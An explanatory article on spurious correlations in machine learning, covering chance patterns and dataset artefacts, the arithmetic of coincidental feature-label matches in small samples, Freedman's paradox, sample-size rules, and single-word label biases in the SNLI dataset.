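# Spurious correlations learned from small samples: how models come to treat chance patterns as reliable signals

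## What a model sees in its training data, and three kinds of pattern it can find there

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a match between a property of the data and the answer a program has to predict, which holds in the data used to develop the program but breaks down in other data. Photographs of cows usually show grass, for example, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that do well on cows in pasture but fail on a cow at the beach. Some spurious correlations come from how people gathered the data. Others are coincidences, and a small dataset can contain many of them.

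### Learning from examples

The most common form of machine learning is supervised learning. A developer collects *examples*, each of which pairs an input with the right answer, called the *label*. A *feature* is any property of the input that a program can use, such as a word in an email or a patch of colour in a photograph. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, illustrates this with a teacher who wants to predict which students will pass the final exam. Last year's students are the examples, their grades on five home assignments are the features, and "passed" or "failed" is the label. The examples form the *training set*, and training turns them into a prediction rule, such as a threshold grade above which the teacher expects a pass. The program that applies the rule is the *model*, and a model that sorts inputs into categories is a *classifier*.

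A person chose the features in the teacher's case. Modern image and language models learn their own features from raw pixels or text, so a developer may not know which features the finished rule depends on.

Training is a search among candidate rules for the one with the lowest average error on the training set. This is called *empirical risk minimization*, "empirical risk" being the textbook name for average error on the examples at hand. In the simplest scheme, the penalty is one point for a wrong answer and none for a correct one. Because the score depends only on the answers, two rules that give the same answers on every training example get the same score, whatever each is based on.

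The developer cares instead about the average error on inputs the model has not seen. The training set is a *sample* from a *population*, which is the whole set of cases the sample came from. If the sample is last year's students, the population is all the students who might take the course. Nobody can measure the error over the population directly, so developers set some labelled examples aside before training and count the model's mistakes on those. This *held-out test set* gives a fair estimate under two conditions. First, the developer must not have used it to choose the model. Seldin warns that comparing two models on the test set and keeping the better one already biases the result. Second, future inputs must come from the same population. When they do not, the difference is called a *distribution shift*. Seldin's example is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and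 then used on Twitter.

### Lucky rules and overfitting

Two things correlate, in the broad sense, when a change in one tends to coincide with a change in the other. The *sample correlation* is the strength of that tendency in a given set of examples, and it can differ a lot from the strength in the population. Two coins tossed together four times will sometimes match on all four tosses, even though the coins are unrelated.

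Rules can be lucky in the same way. Seldin compares training to choosing an archer for a competition by letting every candidate shoot once. A poor archer has a small chance of hitting the bull's-eye, but if enough poor archers try, one of them probably will and will be chosen over a good one. The archers stand for candidate rules, the trial shots for their predictions on the training set, and the competition for new data. Inviting fewer archers lowers the risk of a lucky winner but raises the risk that none of them is good. The variety of the candidate rules is a better guide to the risk of a lucky winner than their number, because similar rules tend to be lucky together.

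Such a selection results in *overfitting*, in which a rule fits the training set markedly better than it fits the population because it has adapted to accidents of the sample. The extreme case is *memorization*, in which a model fits an example through details peculiar to it. Seldin imagines a classifier that has to tell from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. Given the answers for a sample half the size of the student body, a sufficiently flexible model can store them all and make no training errors. It can only guess for the students it has not seen, who make up at least half of the total. On average, half of those guesses will be wrong, so it will err on at least a quarter of all students.

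ID numbers contain no information about birthdays, so there was nothing to learn in that case. A case is harder to spot when the training set contains something worth learning and other patterns that fit just as well.

### Ten photographs of wolves and huskies

Suppose a developer wants a classifier that tells wolves from huskies and has ten photographs, five of each. The wolf photographs all show the animal standing in snow and have a watermark in the lower corner, and none of the husky photographs has either feature. The wolves also have long legs and narrow chests, while the huskies are stockier. Snow, watermark and body shape each match the label in all ten photographs.

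The wolf pictures came from a stock-photo agency that stamps every picture it sells, and the husky pictures came from husky owners' online albums, where pictures aren't stamped. Snow appears in about half of the agency's wolf pictures and about half of the albums' husky pictures, but the developer happened to draw wolf pictures with snow and husky pictures without it.

Snow is a *chance pattern*: the match exists only in the sample drawn, and it fades as more independent examples arrive. The watermark is a *dataset artefact*. The way the developer collected the pictures created the match, and further collecting from the same two sources would reproduce it. Body shape is a *genuine pattern*, a relation between feature and label that holds in new data, including data that someone else collected elsewhere. The differences show only outside the ten photographs:

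| Rule | The ten photographs | New pictures from the agency and the albums | Pictures by visitors to a wildlife park, with snow equally common behind both animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow means wolf | All correct | About half correct | About half correct |
| Watermark means wolf | All correct | All correct | Calls every animal a husky |
| Wolf's build means wolf | All correct | All correct | All correct |

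Training has access only to the first column of results. Reduced to these features, the training set is a list with five entries reading "yes, yes, yes, wolf" and five reading "no, no, no, husky". Swapping the snow and body-shape columns leaves the list unchanged, so no procedure that works from the list alone can determine which column is the coincidence. Holding back three of the ten pictures as a test set would not help, since snow matches the label in those three as well. Identifying the coincidence requires more pictures, pictures from another source, or some knowledge of wolves or of stock-photo agencies.

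*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) describes a simple classifier trained on 20 photographs, chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. The researchers deliberately built a bad classifier to test whether people would notice the fault. The experiment therefore shows what a model does when the background matches the label in its training data, but not how often such matches arise by accident.

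PASCAL VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs for comparing image classifiers. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found that about a fifth of its horse pictures carried a source tag, and that a classifier with excellent test scores relied mainly on the tag. When they added the tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer switched from "car" to "horse". The tags were unplanned. The pictures came from an automated crawl of the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright mark, according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The organizers and participants of the competition that used the collection overlooked the marks for years. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) found that a different type of model also learned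 to use them, and explains that a model cannot detect during training that a feature which works well there will be unwanted in use.

### Core features, shortcuts and inductive bias

The *core feature* is the one that determines the label in the intended task, here the shape of the animal. Some papers call it the "relevant" or "invariant" feature. It depends on the task as much as on the data. For a program that sorts pictures by copyright owner, the core feature would be the watermark. A genuine pattern need not involve the core feature. Huskies often wear collars and wolves hardly ever do, so a collar is decent evidence for "husky" in almost any collection of pictures, even though it doesn't determine whether the animal is a husky.

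A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation, so it works on familiar data and fails when conditions change. Geirhos and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a rule that works on new data from the same source as the training set but fails on data from elsewhere. They say that a rule that fits the training set but fails on new data from the same source uses "overfitting features". By these definitions, the watermark rule is a shortcut and the snow rule is overfitting. The wider usage covers both and suits small samples better, because with ten photographs the developer cannot yet tell which of the two faults the model has. A model may also give some weight to snow, some to the watermark and some to shape, in which case it fails on only some unusual pictures.

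Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one training arrives at. The choice depends on the learning method's *inductive bias*, which is its preference among functions that fit equally well. This bias comes from the design of the model and the way training adjusts it.

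Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the effect with a toy problem in which they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could have used shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned location. It did well on new images with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when the researchers placed the shapes elsewhere. Every unit in a layer of this network receives input from every position in the image. A convolutional network trained on the same pictures would have been unable to take that shortcut, because it applies the same small filters across the whole image.

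Models differed in a similar way on the horse pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues also examined a neural network fine-tuned on the PASCAL collection, which responded to the horse and rider. Cutting out the tag left its decision almost unchanged. This comparison is less controlled, because the network had already learned from other images.

### What authors mean by "spurious"

The word "spurious" has no settled meaning in this literature. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) make this complaint about language research in particular in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither thing causes the other, whether a third factor causes both or they coincide by chance. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), on the stored records that AI agents consult, uses this causal sense, but few other papers do. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 machine learning papers and recorded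 the reasons each gave for objecting to spurious correlations, allowing several per paper. Failure to generalize to new data came up in 126 papers, irrelevance to the task in 104, and causation in only 12.

A correlation can be spurious in one sense but not in another. The height of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon governs both, which makes the correlation spurious to a statistician. Bell and Wang observe that it is nonetheless stable, and that a model could predict tides from it fairly well. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) uses the term only for high sample correlations between variables that are actually uncorrelated, which occur by chance when there are many variables to compare. *UNMASK* (2026) defines the term more loosely, as any attribute that shifts the probability of a label in the training data, which read literally includes the wolf's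 body shape.

Here, "spurious correlation" covers both chance patterns and dataset artefacts, because neither carries over to new data from elsewhere. This definition does not depend on causation. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls correlations spurious because they tend to change when the data distribution shifts, and *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) describes a spurious feature as one that predicts the label in training but not necessarily in testing.

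The phrase "new data" is a weak point in the definition. Bell and Wang note that researchers rarely say which data a correlation should generalize to, and that no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset. For example, waterbirds do live near water. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls that correlation "world-induced" but still counts it as spurious, because the task is to judge the bird by its own characteristics. Under a test of generalization, whether the correlation is spurious depends on where the classifier will be used. The background is good evidence for classifying photos in a birdwatcher's album but misleading for a picture of a duck on a lawn. In the Waterbirds dataset, built to study spurious correlations, the match between bird and background is an artefact because researchers chose how often the two agree.

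The survey's other category, "sampling-induced" correlation, refers to biased collection, not chance, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. The survey's formal account excludes chance patterns because it assumes that drawing the examples introduces no error of its own. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) does list scarce data and sampling noise among the causes, along with over-represented groups. But much of the theory concerns correlations built into the source of the data, and those results need further argument before they can be applied to chance patterns.

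## How often features match the labels by coincidence

Snow matched the label in all ten wolf and husky photographs by coincidence. The probability of such a match is easy to calculate. It is low for a single feature chosen in advance, but much higher for at least one feature in a large collection.

### Perfect matches

A feature that appears in each example independently with probability 1/2, whatever the label, matches the first label with probability 1/2, the first two with probability 1/4, and all n with probability 1/2^n. A feature that disagrees with every label is just as useful to a model, which can reverse the rule and take snow to mean "husky". This is equally likely, so the chance of a perfect match in either direction is 2^(1−n). For ten examples, that is 1 in 512.

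A model usually has many features to choose from. With d features and n examples, the expected number of perfect matches is d × 2^(1−n). For 1,000 features and ten examples, that is 1,000/512, or about two. If the features are independent of one another, the probability of at least one perfect match is 1 − (511/512)^1,000, or about 86%. With 20 examples, the expected number of matches falls to about 0.002.

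| Examples | Chance that one given feature matches | Expected matches among 1,000 features | Expected matches among 1,000,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 16 | 62.5 | 62,500 |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 2.0 | 1,953 |
| 20 | 1 in 524,288 | 0.002 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 1 in 537 million | 0.000002 | 0.002 |

Each extra example halves the expected number of perfect matches, so the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. To keep the expected number at or below a small value ε, n must be at least 1 + log₂(d/ε). For ε = 0.01, that means 18 examples for a thousand features, 28 for a million and 38 for a billion.

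When the two classes are the same size, a feature is most likely to match the labels by chance if it is present in half of all pictures, like heads in a coin toss. A feature present in a tenth of all pictures has only about a 1 in 85,000 chance of perfectly separating five wolves from five huskies.

Imperfect matches remain likely in much larger samples than perfect ones do. Among 1,000 coin-toss features, about 12 will either agree or disagree with at least 16 of 20 labels. Even with 100 examples, three or four will agree or disagree with at least 65 labels. Many learning methods give weight to any feature that improves the fit, so a match doesn't have to be perfect to influence the model.

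### The largest chance correlation

Many features are continuous, such as brightness or gene activity, and the usual measure of how well they match the labels is the correlation coefficient. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when there is no linear relation. In a sample of n examples, an irrelevant feature's correlation with the labels varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 0.14 for 50 examples.

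The largest of many such correlations lies much further out. The probability that a normally distributed quantity falls more than t standard deviations from its mean shrinks roughly as e^(−t²/2). Among d features, the most extreme one should therefore lie near the value of t at which d × e^(−t²/2) equals 1, which is t = √(2 ln d). Multiplying by the standard deviation gives

largest chance correlation ≈ √(2 ln(d) / n).

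With 1,000 irrelevant features and 50 examples, the largest correlation expected by chance is about 0.53, which many fields would consider a respectable finding. With 5,000 examples, it is about 0.05. This formula also contains the logarithm of the number of features, but the correlation falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as much data.

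Fan, Guo and Hao (2010) derive this formula for independent, normally distributed features in *Variance Estimation Using Refitted Cross-validation in Ultrahigh Dimensional Regression*. The formula gives slightly high values, and their more exact result replaces √(2 ln d) with √(2 ln m) − ln(4π ln m) / (2√(2 ln m)), where m is 2d because an extreme correlation can be positive or negative. This lowers the figure for 50 examples from 0.53 to about 0.47, and for 5,000 examples from 0.053 to 0.047. They also prove a lower bound, which implies that the largest of 1,000 chance correlations at n = 50 exceeds 0.24 with a probability of more than 95%.

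Correlations of this size can cause a model to miss genuine patterns. Fan, Guo and Hao give the example of an outcome that depends strongly on one feature (weight 2), weakly on a second (weight 0.3) and otherwise on random noise. If an irrelevant feature happens to have a correlation of 0.5 with the noise, a selection procedure may well pick it ahead of the second feature. The model then appears more accurate than it is, because it is fitting noise that will be different in the next sample.

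### Multiple comparisons and Freedman's paradox

Testing many features creates what statisticians call the *multiple comparisons* problem. A standard significance test computes a *p-value*, which is how often pure noise would produce a relation at least as strong as the one observed. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant, so a single irrelevant feature passes one time in 20. Among 50 irrelevant features, 2.5 pass on average, and if the tests are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one does.

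*Example: Data-Snooping in Stepwise Regression* (2015), a page of teaching material, uses 100 rows of data with 50 features and an outcome, all random numbers. A regression, which predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of features, correctly showed no sign of a relation when it included all 50 features (p = 0.73). Stepwise regression, which adds and removes features one at a time based on statistical tests, kept two features, and the resulting model was significant on a standard test. With a more lenient threshold, stepwise regression kept six features, and that model was also significant.

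The statistician David Freedman described this effect, now called *Freedman's paradox*, in 1983. He fitted a regression to noise, discarded the features that looked weakest, and fitted a second regression to the rest on the same data. Freedman ran this simulation ten times, and Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, repeated it 1,000 times with 100 rows and 50 features, keeping the features whose individual p-values were below 0.25. The average p-value of the whole model fell from 0.50 before the screening to 0.011 after it. The second p-value is misleading because the test assumes that the features were chosen without looking at the outcome.

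Chance matches distort the estimated size of an effect as well as its significance. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, ran stepwise regression on 10,000 noise datasets with 40 rows and 20 features. The true weights were all zero, so 95% of the 95% confidence intervals for the selected features' weights should have contained zero, but only 42% did. In a further simulation, one feature had a real but weak effect of 0.05. When stepwise selection kept that feature, the average estimate was 0.168, more than three times the true value, because a weak feature tends to be selected only in samples where chance has exaggerated its effect.

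Lukacs and colleagues attribute the problem to choosing a single best model from a small sample and then drawing conclusions from that model alone. They stress that stepwise regression is not specifically at fault and that most methods would do much the same. Ordinary classifier training also fits their description of the problem.

### Why the smaller class sets the limit

The total number of examples can be misleading when one class is much rarer than the other. A set of 1,000 medical scans with only five tumours contains a lot of information about healthy tissue but very little about tumours.

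Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, analyse this case with a coin-toss feature unrelated to the class. They call the rare class "positive" and the common class "negative". The feature takes the same value in all the positives with probability 2^(1−n), the same formula as before except that n now counts only the positives. With one positive example, this is true of every feature, since there is only one value. With five, the probability is 1 in 16, so about 62 out of 1,000 irrelevant features will take the same value in all the positives.

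Negative examples can then rule out these candidates. If all five tumour scans are dark in one corner, but so are half of the healthy scans, the healthy scans are good evidence against using that feature. Five negatives reduce the expected number of perfect matches from 62 to two, the same as for ten examples in the table above. Fifty negatives would almost certainly leave no perfect matches.

Negatives are less useful for ruling out rare features. Hackstein and Bender mention copyright tags, which may hardly ever occur among the negatives. The tags on the PASCAL horse pictures were a dataset artefact, but the arithmetic for rare chance patterns is similar. If a feature, such as an unusual word in an email, is present in 1% of inputs whatever the class, each additional positive example multiplies the chance of a perfect match by 0.01, because the word must appear there too. Each additional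 negative multiplies it by only 0.99, because the word would probably be absent anyway. About 460 negatives therefore reduce the chance of a match as much as one positive does. With two positives, 98 negatives and 100,000 independent features this rare, between three and four features on average will be present in both positives and absent from every negative.

A surplus of negatives can also make training harder. Hackstein and Bender trained classifiers on medical images with 100 positives and a varying number of negatives. They made one hospital's images common among the positives and rare among the negatives. Accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of class and hospital, was lowest with equal numbers of positives and negatives, improved with a moderate surplus of negatives, and fell again when negatives outnumbered positives by 30 to 1. The experiment is evidence that adding negatives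 has diminishing value, but it doesn't measure how often coincidences arise, because the researchers planted the correlation.

### Rules for sample size

Estimating a single correlation to within 0.2 with 95% confidence takes about 100 examples when the true correlation is zero, which is the hardest case. Estimating it to within 0.1 takes about 400. Both numbers follow from the standard deviation of 1/√n, which gives a margin of error of about 1.96/√n. With 50 examples, the margin is about 0.28, even for a single feature chosen in advance.

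Medical researchers have long used a rule of thumb called "one in ten", which allows one feature for every ten *events*. When the outcome has two categories, the events are the cases in the smaller one. In a study of 200 patients, the rule allows two features if 20 patients die and ten if 100 die.

The one-in-ten rule requires examples in proportion to the number of features, whereas the number of examples needed to rule out perfect matches grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The logarithm applies when a model relies on the single best feature out of d, while the one-in-ten rule is for models that estimate a weight for every feature at once, so that small accidental contributions add up. A regression on k irrelevant features and n examples accounts for about k/n of the variation in the outcome by chance. In Alexej's simulations, with 50 features and 100 rows, this fraction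 averaged 0.50 before screening.

The choice of ten events per feature has weak support. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* (van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) compares three well-known simulation studies of the rule and finds that only one supports it. Another concluded that ten was too cautious because severe problems occurred mainly at two to four, and the third found that substantial problems could persist above ten.

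Van Smeden and colleagues simulated 465 scenarios with 10,000 datasets each. They trace much of the disagreement to datasets in which the features predict the outcome perfectly, which statisticians call *separation*. Like the perfect matches above, separation becomes more likely with fewer examples and more features, although a strong genuine relation can also cause it. Standard logistic regression, a common method for two-category outcomes, has no finite best weights for such data. Some researchers therefore dropped these datasets from their simulations, but they used different methods to detect them, and dropping them removes the samples with the strongest apparent relations. Total sample size also affected the accuracy of the weights, so the ratio of events to features does not determine accuracy by itself.

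Any ratio of events to features has to count every feature the developer considered. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, a review of 84 studies, cites guidelines that still treat ten events per candidate feature as a minimum, and notes that candidates include features dropped along the way. Dropped features count because, as Freedman's paradox shows, if a model keeps two features out of 50, all 50 had a chance to match the labels by coincidence. A single variable can also require several parameters, so *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* recommends dividing the number of events by the number of estimated parameters instead of the number of named variables.

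Newer sample-size criteria take account of how common the outcome is and how well the model is likely to perform. *Clinical and Laboratory Prediction of Histopathologically Complicated Acute Appendicitis* reports a calculation of this kind for 50 candidate parameters, which required about 1,540 patients, including 340 with the outcome. That is about seven events per parameter, fewer than the old rule requires. The study had 500 patients, including 111 with the outcome, or about two events per parameter.

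These formulas are for regression. Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology*, report that many other machine learning methods have no established formula and typically need more data than regression does. Developers usually have to train on increasing amounts of data to see where performance levels off.

### Correlated features and features that a network builds

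The calculations so far mostly assume that the features are independent, but real features are correlated. Snow tends to come with a bright background, and neighbouring pixels have similar values.

When features overlap, their perfect matches come in clusters. The expected number of matches stays the same, because expectations add up whether or not the features are related. Suppose 1,000 coin-toss features are actually 100 distinct features, each appearing ten times. The expected number of perfect matches on ten examples is still about two, but the chance of at least one drops from 86% to 18%, and matches come in groups of ten.

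The largest chance correlation is less sensitive to overlap between features. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, simulated 1,000 irrelevant features, first all independent and then with half of them strongly correlated with one another (at 0.8). The distribution of the largest correlation changed little, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of features. Even removing the 500 overlapping features entirely would lower √(2 ln d) by only about 5%. Overlap has to be very extensive to reduce the largest chance correlation much.

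Combining features makes close coincidental matches more likely. A simulation in *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* used 60 examples and 6,400 independent features, with one feature as the target. The best weighted sum of four other features was practically indistinguishable from the target. If the target were the activity of a gene that causes a disease, four unrelated genes would appear to predict the disease about as well.

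Fan, Shao and Zhou study the general case using the *maximum spurious correlation*, the highest correlation that any weighted sum of s features, chosen from a pool of p, achieves with an outcome unrelated to all of them. They compare real findings against it. In data from 90 people, they predicted the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements of gene activity. A standard selection method chose 25 of the measurements, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the actual values. That is lower than the 0.99 that the best 23 measurements would typically reach with an outcome of pure noise. Only much smaller models did better than chance. A model with three measurements reached 0.70, just above the 0.69 that noise would exceed one time in ten.

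A neural network can find more chance matches because it builds its own features and adjusts them to fit the same labels. In the earlier coin-toss example, with 1,000 features and 20 examples, the expected number of perfect matches was 0.002. The model could also use whether two features agree, for instance whether snow and a collar are both present or both absent. There are 499,500 such pairs, and each agreement is a fair coin toss, so the expected number of perfect matches rises to almost one. Combinations of three or more features add many millions more candidates.

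At some point, counting features stops being informative. Ten examples allow only 1,024 yes/no patterns, so a million features must include many duplicates on that sample. The useful count is the number of distinct patterns the model can produce on its examples, which is in line with Seldin's point about the variety of the candidate rules. A model that can produce all 1,024 patterns can fit any labels on those ten examples. Some developers keep a trained network's features fixed and learn only a weighted sum of them, which makes d countable again. But if there are at least as many linearly independent features as examples, the weighted sum can also fit any labels exactly.

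The results on maximum spurious correlation are for weighted sums of features that exist before training. Applying them to a network that builds its own features is an extrapolation, since the d in the formulas has no obvious counterpart in such a network and the network's inductive bias also matters.

An analyst can estimate the level of chance matches without knowing d by randomly shuffling the outcomes among the examples. Any relation that remains is a coincidence. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* applies a version of this check to 148 samples from prostate cancer patients. After a regression predicted one gene's activity from the others, the remaining errors correlated more strongly with the other genes than they did in shuffled data, so chance alone could not explain those correlations. The check works less well for an *overparameterized* model, one large enough to fit every training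 example exactly whatever the labels, because it can reach a perfect training score on the shuffled data too.

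## What more data removes and what it leaves in place

More data weakens chance patterns but not dataset artefacts, because each new batch collected in the same way has the same surplus of matches between feature and label.

Suppose a cinema chain hosts film reviews on its website, half positive and half negative, and a developer downloads them to train a classifier. The first ten reviews that mention popcorn are all positive. This may be a coincidence. Or the chain, which sells popcorn, may delete half of the negative reviews that mention it. Or people who mention popcorn may enjoy their films more, so that two-thirds of such reviews are positive on any website. For each case, the table shows the expected share of positive reviews among those that mention popcorn, including the first ten, as their number grows.

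| Reviews that mention popcorn | Coincidence | The chain deletes half of the negative ones | Popcorn lovers enjoy films more |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| First 100 | 55% | 70% | 70% |
| First 1,000 | 50.5% | 67% | 67% |
| 1,000 from a newspaper that deletes nothing | 50% | 50% | 67% |

If the match is a coincidence, the surplus of five positive reviews remains as more reviews come in, but it becomes negligible relative to the total. Downloading more reviews from the chain will therefore expose a coincidence, but it can't distinguish deletion from real enthusiasm, since the share settles at 67% in both cases. To tell those two apart, the developer needs the newspaper's reviews or some knowledge of how the chain runs its website.

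### The arithmetic of biased collection

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) analyse this kind of bias with a simple model in *Competency Problems*. A collector draws examples from a population in which a feature is unrelated to a two-valued label, so half of the examples with the feature are positive. Whenever an example has the feature and a negative label, the collector rejects it with probability r and draws another. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model reasonably approximates the result of many kinds of human bias, not that people build datasets this way.

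Out of 200 examples with the feature, the collector keeps all 100 positive ones and, on average, 100 × (1 − r) of the negative ones. The expected share of positives is therefore

p = 1 / (2 − r).

The share is 1/2 when r is 0 and 1 when the collector rejects every negative example. For the cinema chain, r is 0.5 and the share is two-thirds. When r is 0.1, the share is 0.526.

In a sample with n occurrences of the feature, the observed share varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. (Gardner and colleagues mistakenly print this formula with p(1 − p) squared, but their significance test uses the correct version.) For an unbiased feature (p = 0.5), the standard deviation is 0.5/√n. This noise shrinks as n grows, but a biased feature's shift from 0.5 to p doesn't depend on n.

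With ten occurrences and r = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.16, about six times the shift of 0.026, so chance affects the observed share far more than the collector does. The standard deviation equals the shift at about 360 occurrences, and beyond that the artefact has the larger effect.

To test whether an observed share p̂ is too high to be a coincidence, Gardner and colleagues express its distance from 1/2 in standard deviations. The result is the test statistic z. Solving for the share gives the threshold above which a feature counts as significant:

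threshold = 1/2 + z / (2√n).

z depends on how many features the analyst tests. For a single word and a 1% significance level, z is 2.33. Testing a vocabulary of 28,000 words at that level would produce about 280 false alarms, so Gardner and colleagues apply a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each word is then tested at a level of about 1 in 2.8 million, which raises z to about 4.96. With this z, the threshold is 75% for a word that occurs 100 times, 58% for one that occurs 1,000 times and 52.5% for one that occurs 10,000 times.

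An artefact with r = 0.1 reaches the corrected threshold at about 8,900 occurrences. With that many, the test detects it only half the time, because the observed share is as likely to fall below 0.526 as above it. Detecting it 90% of the time takes about 14,000. An analyst who had suspected this one word from the start would need no correction and would reach the threshold at about 1,950 occurrences.

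The test has little power in small datasets. A word that always occurs with the same label must occur at least 22 times to be significant at the corrected level in an exact version of the test. In very large datasets, even a tiny bias becomes significant. Gardner and colleagues conclude that larger datasets are more likely to have artefacts, and they found far fewer significant words in a 24% sample of one dataset than in the whole. But the collection bias was the same in both. With a quarter of the data, a word's share has to be about twice as far from the baseline to be significant, so a short list of significant words may only mean that the dataset is small.

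### Words that predict the label in SNLI

The dataset was the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 550,000 training examples. Each example pairs a *premise*, a sentence that describes a photograph, with a second sentence, the *hypothesis*. The label records whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The three labels are equally common, so the baseline probability of each label, given that a word appears, is one-third.

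A very large number of words passed the corrected test, although a single word should carry little information about how two sentences relate. The most extreme is "nobody". Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, count 2,368 training examples that contain it and are labelled "contradiction", and only 13 with another label. A word this common passes the test if more than about 38% of its examples have the same label. A likely cause is that the paid workers who wrote the hypotheses often negated the premise when they needed a contradiction.

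Earlier studies had ranked words by how unevenly their labels were distributed. That method picks out words like "nobody" but misses common words with a slight imbalance. Gardner and colleagues found the strongest statistical evidence for the label "neutral" in the words "for" and "to", and for "entailment" in the word "there".

Gardner and colleagues then checked whether a model trained on SNLI had learned these imbalances. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest test statistics and the 50 with the lowest, and gave the model each word alone, once as the premise and once as the hypothesis, leaving the other sentence empty. The average probability the model assigned to the label was higher for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. A different model trained on RTE, a dataset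 about a hundredth the size, showed a difference of only 2.2 points. They attribute this to the smaller dataset, though the change of model could also have contributed.

One-word inputs are unnatural, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat the same words differently in a sentence. Serrano and colleagues used ordinary test sentences and compared a model's accuracy on examples where a word appeared with its usual label and examples where it appeared with a different one. Models trained on SNLI were more accurate on the usual pairings, by a margin that would occur less than once in 10²² trials if the errors were spread at random. Such a small p-value shows that there is a gap, but not how large it is. Serrano and colleagues note that part of the gap may be due to the unusual examples being of lower quality.

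### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

The significance test rules out coincidence. Gardner and colleagues treat the remaining correlations as artefacts because they also assume that no single feature in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the label. They call tasks that meet this condition *competency problems*. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually accompanies praise, but a competent reader knows that it can also be negated or sarcastic, and doesn't judge a review by that word alone. They accept that the word is useful for sorting reviews, but they want to test whether a machine understands language.

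In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that this treats very different correlations alike. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with a positive label. We can easily imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but not reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the label, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

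Eisenstein shows that a word can correlate with the label without affecting it, as "pizza" does, and can also affect the label without correlating with it. If half of all positive sentences and half of all negative ones contained a negation such as "wasn't", the word "great" would appear equally often in both and carry no information by itself, but changing it to "awful" would still reverse the label every time. Correlations vanish like this only when the proportions are exactly right, which almost never happens in real language. Nearly every word is therefore spurious by the standard of Gardner and colleagues, and Eisenstein concludes that identifying the correlations that matter requires knowledge of the task.

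Schwartz and Stanovsky distinguish three definitions of "spurious" in language research. Some researchers mean a correlation with no apparent reason, such as the one between "cat" and contradiction in SNLI. This definition is partly subjective, since "not" also correlates with contradiction, but for an obvious reason. Others mean a correlation that fails to generalize to new contexts, without specifying how large the failure must be. Gardner and colleagues avoid both judgements by counting every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious.

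The natural remedy, if every such correlation is spurious, is *balancing*: adding, removing or reweighting examples until each word is equally common with every label. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this does either too little or too much. In their toy dataset, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. The data are balanced because each word occurs once with each label, but a model can still memorize that "very good" is positive, and will then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this, but it would require adding each phrase again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. The same happens in any dataset if the balancing covers combinations as long as the longest document. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing is useful.

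Serrano and colleagues reweighted SNLI to balance 3,866 words at once, which reduced the average imbalance from 0.057 to 0.040. But in a random sample of 200 two-word sequences, the average imbalance rose from 0.059 to 0.122. Models trained on the reweighted data still showed strong evidence of bias. One possible explanation is that the models could recover the old correlations from word pairs. Another is that reweighting adds no variety, since it changes how much the 13 unusual examples of "nobody" count but adds no new ones.

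Editing existing examples adds variety, but it can carry a bias into the new ones. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong assumptions about independence, edits remove single-word artefacts if they change the label about half the time for each word. If every edit reverses the label, any word the editor leaves in place stays just as imbalanced, but towards the opposite label. In a set of yes/no questions where edits changed the answer a little less than half the time for a typical word, almost no words in the edited versions were significantly correlated with an answer. In a set of film reviews where every edit reversed the label, the edited reviews were no more balanced than the originals.

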